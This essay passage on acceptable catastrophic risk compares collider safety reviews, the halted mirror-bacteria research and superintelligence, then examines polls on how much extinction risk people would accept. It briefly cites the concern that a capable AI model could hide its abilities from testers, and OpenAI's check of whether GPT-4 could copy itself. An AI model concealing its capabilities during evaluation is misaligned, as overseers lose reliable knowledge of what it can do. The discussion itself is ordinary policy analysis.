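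Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so he isn't claiming that RHIC was likely to kill 120 people. The Moon's survival shows that the risk can't be above a certain level, but the true risk may be zero, and on current theory it is. He argues that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient proof of safety must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows.

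The physicists also misread their own numbers in other ways. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-year run, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one, so the bound allows a better than even chance of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent complained, and said they wouldn't try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also examined ways the bounds might fail altogether. For instance, if strangelets lasted just long enough to do harm on Earth but decayed in space before reaching a star, the survival of stars would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

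Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing perhaps five people. Killing six billion people is more than a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. When he also counted future generations, the limit fell to 10⁻²².

Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 120-death bound, called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. Häggström is also wary of the method when the probability is minute, because a large enough catastrophe can then outweigh anything. That doubt is reasonable when the probability is 10⁻²², but it is a poor objection in the case of AI, where experts estimate the risk in whole percentages. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which is serious however one treats minute probabilities.

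Some physicists proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of an extinction-level impact, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. The same objection applies to anyone who defends a risk from AI by arguing that nuclear war or a pandemic might kill us first, unless AI would reduce those dangers.

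Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits of risk before the next experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the review. The LHC review met neither condition. CERN's management commissioned it, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. Kent himself thanks CERN for financial support in his paper, which shows how hard it is to find an expert with no connection to CERN.

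Opponents also sued, but Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that no lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the LHC was safe. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN is immune from legal process in Switzerland and France, where the machine is located. The CERN Council, in which each of the 20 member states had one vote, could have stopped the machine, but a worried citizen had no way to make those governments listen to the evidence.

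### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently given up a project to create mirror bacteria because of the danger to everyone. Many molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Nobody can make one yet, but some laboratories were working towards it, partly to understand how life works and partly to make drugs that the body would break down slowly.

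In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones, might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much resistance. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably do little to stop them. The scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create one unless compelling new evidence showed it would be safe.

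Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the danger. "We should not be making mirror life," she told the Guardian. She was presumably still curious about mirror cells, but she decided that curiosity wasn't a good enough reason to continue.

Since then, scientists and funders have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. There is still disagreement about intermediate steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists produce useful drugs but would also bring a living mirror cell closer.

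### How AI differs

| | Colliders | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | Bounds for RHIC from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, with zero expected | No agreed figure | Median forecast of 5% among AI researchers |
| Who reviewed it | Mostly physicists, for the laboratories | Scientists from many fields, including some who had worked on it | Mostly the companies, with some outside evaluators |
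| Who could stop it | The governments in charge | Researchers and their funders | Governments acting together |
| Discovery given up | None | Living mirror cells | None for long |

The 5% comes from the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, and it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Other forecasts are similar. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. Even a 3% risk is 1.5 million times the bound that Kent found inadequate.

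The collider physicists could also point out that similar collisions had happened many times in nature. AI companies have no comparable evidence that a planet can survive building a superintelligence, so they have to test each system themselves. Häggström thinks their tests can't establish safety, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, a clever enough model could hide its abilities, and the testers are exposed to the model before they know whether it is safe. He also sees a resemblance between the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere and OpenAI's 2023 assessment of GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, said more research was needed, and released it.

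The reviewers also had different interests. CERN's physicists reached a conclusion that let their own machine start, while Adamala's ended her own project. CERN's physicists were very probably right, but people outside the field have more reason to trust an expert whose conclusion goes against her own interests. Bengio wants independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety methods, according to Fortune (2025). He has also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that doesn't act on its own and can help check systems that do.

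Biologists' decision not to make mirror bacteria is a counterexample to Altman's 2019 remark, quoted by Häggström, that "technology happens because it is possible". But their choice was unusually easy, because few laboratories were involved, little money was at stake, and chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living cell. Their resolve also hasn't really been tested, because nobody is close to succeeding. An AI company that stopped would give up an enormous income and might be overtaken within months. The potential benefits of superintelligence are also far greater than those of a mirror cell or a new particle, so someone could refuse any measurable risk for physics and accept a larger one for AI without being inconsistent.

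### What the public says

Polls generally find that far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. In small paid surveys described in the blog post *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 6% of American respondents thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one.

These results suggest that Häggström's referendum would fail in the United States. Voters in other countries might decide differently.

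None of these polls measures how much extinction risk people would accept. Ben, who would build superintelligence despite a 20% chance of extinction, might well tell a pollster that he is very concerned, while Anna, who would refuse to build it at 2%, might say that she is not. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction.

People's concern about extinction is a poor guide even to what they want done about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, of whom 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all the voters put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is an overstatement, though, because a voter may care a great deal about extinction but expect it in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent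 it. Ranking the cost of living higher doesn't mean that someone has agreed to risk extinction for better AI.

### What risk people would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a much more relevant survey, in which half of 933 Australians would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%.

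The other half presumably includes people who would accept 1% or more, and perhaps some who weren't sure. That group is surprisingly large, so Aaronson's 2% may be less eccentric than it sounds, although he was offered only knowledge in return and "catastrophe" need not mean that everyone dies. If a majority could consent for everyone, these respondents would be almost evenly split at a risk of 1%.

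Far more of the respondents agreed about waiting. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and AI would otherwise end all deaths immediately, then about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, at the present rate, and the lower risk would save an average of 360 million. Someone who only counted deaths should therefore refuse the delay. The respondents may have doubted that AI would save so many people, or may have thought the end of humanity worse than the same number of separate deaths. The question, as Noetel describes it, didn't include a cure for ageing.

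A refusal can also mean that people don't believe the offer. In the same small American surveys, only 51% favoured a world in which nobody lacked anything. One commenter suggested that people distrust whatever sounds too good to be true, and another suggested that many can't answer a hypothetical question if they think the situation is impossible. Some of the Australians who turned down 20 more years of life may not have believed the offer. To separate disbelief from other reasons for refusing, a survey could ask the same people what risk they would accept from an operation that offered them those 20 years.

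Noetel also found that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. He says that even the lower expert estimates put AI's risk 4,000 times higher, which would be about 600,000 deaths a year. The survey shows how much safety people think they are entitled to, but not how much risk they would accept, because the question offered them nothing in return for more danger. People can also tolerate little risk without believing that the danger is real. In October 2025, only 25% of Australians said that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

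Consent also has to be informed, and experts cannot yet give voters a precise estimate of the risk. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in the last thousand operations. Voters deciding on superintelligence would have to rely on forecasters, researchers and company heads, whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from 2% to 25%, according to Noetel. Since voters are divided at a 1% risk, the result could depend on which estimate they believed. They would also need the basic terms explained. The researcher who ran the small American surveys also questioned 38 people at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, in late 2024, and only 63% could say what AGI stands for.
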